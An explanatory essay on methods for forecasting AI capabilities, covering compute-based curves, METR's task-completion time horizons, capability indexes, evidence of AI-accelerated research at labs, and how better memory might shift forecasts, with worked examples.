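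A compute-based forecast can go out of date quickly in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, about what it takes to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, are enough for a score of 54% on the MATH problems. Their other estimate, which accounts for the date, is 94% for models of that size.

The curve's good results on the other benchmarks also come from a fairly easy test. The researchers checked the curve only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered, so the results don't show that it would predict the score of a model trained with ten times as much. Even a flat line that ignored compute was off by just 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

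Pre-training compute also doesn't measure most kinds of memory. Two mixture-of-experts models can use the same compute and store very different numbers of parameters, and the curve doesn't account for context windows or the tokens a model spends on an answer. The curve is most useful for estimating what models can do at a given training budget with current methods. A forecaster has to estimate any gain from new kinds of memory separately.

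### Extending a capability trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that we can write as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, H is the horizon at 50% success, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 4 hours and b is 0.6, the model completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is 48 minutes.

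METR's estimates of the 50% horizon rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR also doesn't measure every model, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so gaps in the chart don't mean that progress stopped.

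The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One bias that could change the doubling time is still untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest workers, those tasks would look shorter than they should.

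A tenfold increase in task length is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the rapid growth in those years.

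These uncertainties change forecast dates substantially. Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That would happen in about June 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in about March 2028 if each takes seven months, as METR originally estimated. If the 16-hour figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, these dates would move five to eight months earlier or later.

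The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate of 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. The index is good for comparing rates of progress, but a point on it has no fixed practical meaning, so you can't tell from a score of 180 what a model would be able to do.

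On 20 November, METR published new results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

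### Benchmarks and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Putting these figures into the formula above, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough, because each curve is based on two numbers and the 80% values are far below the task lengths in the table. But it shows how much the choice of success rate matters, since the same agents seem to be improving quickly when judged at 50% and slowly when judged at 80%.

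In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and also finds slow growth at 80% success. At that success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can grade, while real work is messier.

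Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons are a poor estimate of how long agents can work unsupervised in a company. His case against the growth rate is weaker, because by the calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the average success rate will therefore understate progress.

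### Modelling the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. One of its milestones is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group at first used METR's horizons to estimate how capable such a system would have to be. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he had reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. If the 80% horizon is now 2 hours, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, these two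 changes alone would move the milestone from 64 months away to 40.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

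In November, new evidence suggested that progress was much faster than their model had predicted. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed it.

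Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated. Even if they didn't, progress could have risen by much less than productivity because experiments still need time and compute, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a gain in productivity as an equal gain in progress.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

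| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating how good AI is at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
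| Extrapolating employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree partly because they use much of the same evidence from one company. The February date also depends on the few simulated futures that were very unlikely under the full model. When Lifland and colleagues kept only futures that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. The group wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors.

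Outsiders can't check most of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the published version was "missing too much". METR considered it plausible that the pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

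Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models also show less acceleration than Anthropic's internal ones. A chart that combines both needs to date all models by the same event, such as their release. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year, and the chart dates the latest one by the end of its training, three months before its release, but dates all the earlier ones by their release. The last year's 15 points will then seem to have taken nine months, a rate of 20 points a year.

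### What a steady trend can hide

A trend line combines the effects of training, longer reasoning, better use of context and better harnesses. Suppose an index rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 10 points come from training, 3 from longer reasoning and 2 from the harness. In the second, 4 come from training, 8 from longer reasoning and 3 from the harness. The line is straight, but whether it continues now depends mostly on whether users will pay for even longer reasoning.

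Analysts disagree about what caused the recent trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, two programming harnesses that METR doesn't use in its tests. METR's account of Anthropic attributes the trend mainly to AI's help with research.

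All three could be right about different periods or measures, but they lead to different forecasts. Reinforcement learning becomes expensive to scale, while help from AI may grow as the models improve. A harness can produce a large gain once and then add little more, as with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Do longer tasks need more memory?

According to one argument, a model that can work coherently for one hour can do so for two only if it holds twice as much in working memory or compresses what it has learned into more abstract ideas. If models don't get better at abstraction, the growth of usable memory will limit the growth of time horizons.

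Epoch AI's estimate that a person gets through about 100,000 tokens of reading and thinking a day makes this argument testable. A 16-hour task takes two working days, or 200,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window. An 80-hour task would fill the window. At METR's growth rate, time horizons would go from 16 to 80 hours in about ten months. If the argument is right, the trend should start to slow by early 2027 unless context windows grow or models summarise better.

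However, task length measures how long people take, not how much they have to remember. The 20-disc Tower of Hanoi takes more than a million moves but hardly any memory. Fixing a bug in a large program may take only an hour but require knowledge of far more code than fits in a context window. People's working memory also holds much less than a context window, and they don't need ten times as much of it for a ten-year project as for a one-year project. This suggests that abstraction can mostly take the place of extra memory as projects get longer, but nobody has a good way to measure abstraction, so it is hard to use in a forecast.

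Some forecasters expect lasting memory to make the length of tasks that models can complete jump above its current trend. They argue that this length has grown mainly because models have become better at programming, whereas people can work for decades because they keep learning and manage their memories. A model that could do the same might jump from tasks that take days to tasks that take years.

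A related argument is that each doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, should take less time than the last. Going from one-day to ten-day tasks requires far fewer new skills than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks, so a model that keeps acquiring skills should make the later jumps more quickly. Also, a system that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches.

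The point about infinite horizons follows from the definition and doesn't help predict dates. Someone who had expected steady doubling to be enough would have to move their forecast later if they accepted the point. The argument from skills is stronger, but it assumes that models acquire skills at a steady rate. Long tasks provide fewer training examples, and each attempt takes longer, so models may learn the skills they require more slowly. Lasting memory has so far arrived in parts, such as notes, compaction and retained reasoning, which makes a single sharp break less likely.

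### Converting gains into training compute

A forecaster who expects better memory or tools needs some way to compare them with more training. Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure for this, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). When a change made after training improves a score, its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a search tool adds 5 points. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

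Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tools, prompting, agent software, methods of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The estimates date from 2023 and rely on other people's experiments, so they are mainly of historical interest.

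Compute-equivalent gain is often a poor unit for measuring the effect of memory. No amount of pre-training can teach a model what a company wrote in its private files yesterday, so putting those files in the context window has an unlimited compute-equivalent gain on questions about them, but none on an algebra test. Forecasters also can't simply multiply gains. Two tools that each give a gain of 5 may give little more than 5 together if they fix the same mistakes.

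Zhang and colleagues provide newer evidence, though they don't use this unit. They compared base models with versions that developers had trained further. On MMLU-Pro, the base models were already close to the best scores for their compute, but on the hard MATH problems they scored far below that level. Using a single factor for gains after pre-training would therefore overstate the benefit for knowledge or understate it for mathematics.

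### How much could better memory repair?

Counting failures by cause is often more informative than converting gains into equivalent compute. Suppose an agent attempts 200 long tasks and fails 100. Reviewers attribute 30 failures to lost context, 50 to wrong inferences and 20 to tools that didn't work. Perfect memory could then prevent at most 30 of the failures.

| Hypothetical case | Tasks completed out of 200 |
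|---|---|
| Original agent | 100 |
| Perfect memory, and all 30 affected attempts now succeed | 130 |
| Perfect memory, but 12 of those 30 fail later for another reason | 118 |
| The same, and the extra text in context causes 5 new failures | 113 |
| The same, after new training prevents half the wrong inferences and 20 of those 25 attempts succeed | 133 |

The gain is likely to be smaller than 30 because attempts that lost their context might have failed at a later step even with their context intact. Real memory systems also miss relevant information, and the material they add can distract the model.

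If b is 0.6 in the horizon formula, raising the success rate from 50% to 65% doubles the horizon, which is about four months of progress on METR's trend. Raising it to 56.5% lengthens the horizon by only about 35%. In this example, even the effect of perfect memory would be hard to distinguish on a chart from ordinary progress.

The last row of the table shows how the gain from memory could eventually exceed the original limit. An agent that keeps its context can finish longer tasks, and developers can use those attempts to train a model that makes fewer wrong inferences. The combined gain is then 33 tasks. A forecaster should treat the gain from this further training separately because it takes longer to arrive.

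The limit also depends on how reviewers label the failures. If 10 of the 50 wrong inferences happened because the agent forgot a fact, perfect memory could fix up to 40 failures. The share of each type of failure may also change with task length, so failures on one-hour tasks are weak evidence of how much memory would help on month-long tasks.

### How forecasts have fared

Several forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asked a panel to predict the score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14%, but the later score was 33%. A METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts from mid-January already looked much too conservative a month later. Mowshowitz notes that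 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's central estimate of about 2.

Forecasts of practical use and hardware have more often been too optimistic. Real work at OpenAI and Google falls far short of the extrapolated horizons, and Nesov's dates for large-memory systems now look too early. Public evidence also doesn't confirm the prediction that developers would solve continual learning in 2026.

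This record is too small and selective to support a precise correction, since people are more likely to write about a surprising miss than an accurate forecast. Some outcomes are also uncertain. Greenblatt's upper figure of 1.3, for example, is at the edge of the range that METR considers plausible. But the pattern is a good reason to use wide ranges and to forecast test scores and useful work separately.

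### Making a forecast that others can check

Suppose someone predicts that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks by mid-2027. AISI's cybersecurity results suggest that this could be true of a model with a large token budget and false of the same model with a small one. A checkable version would name a set of tasks that take skilled people 167 hours and predict that a publicly available model will complete at least half of them by that date, using a specified harness and at most 100 million tokens per attempt.

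The forecast also needs a range. The two doubling times and the possible error in METR's values give dates from about January 2027 to November 2028 for tasks like METR's. Even this range assumes that the combined effect of the trend's causes stays the same. A forecaster could reasonably rely on the trend for the next year and give more weight to causes and compute for later years, when a change in what drives progress would matter more.

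To find out what memory contributes, researchers should change one resource at a time and then change both together, with the same model and tasks. These results are invented:

| | Usual reasoning budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Usual memory | 40% | 46% |
| Better memory | 44% | 60% |

Better memory alone adds 4 points and a larger reasoning budget alone adds 6, but together they add 20. A forecaster who had only the separate results would expect a score of 50% from the combination and miss half the gain. A forecaster who had only the scores before and after both changes might credit memory with all 20 points.

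Researchers could repeat this test on tasks of several lengths and record why attempts fail. If lost context causes a growing share of failures as tasks get longer, an expected improvement in memory should move the forecast date for month-long tasks earlier. If wrong inferences cause most failures at every length, the same improvement should change the forecast very little.
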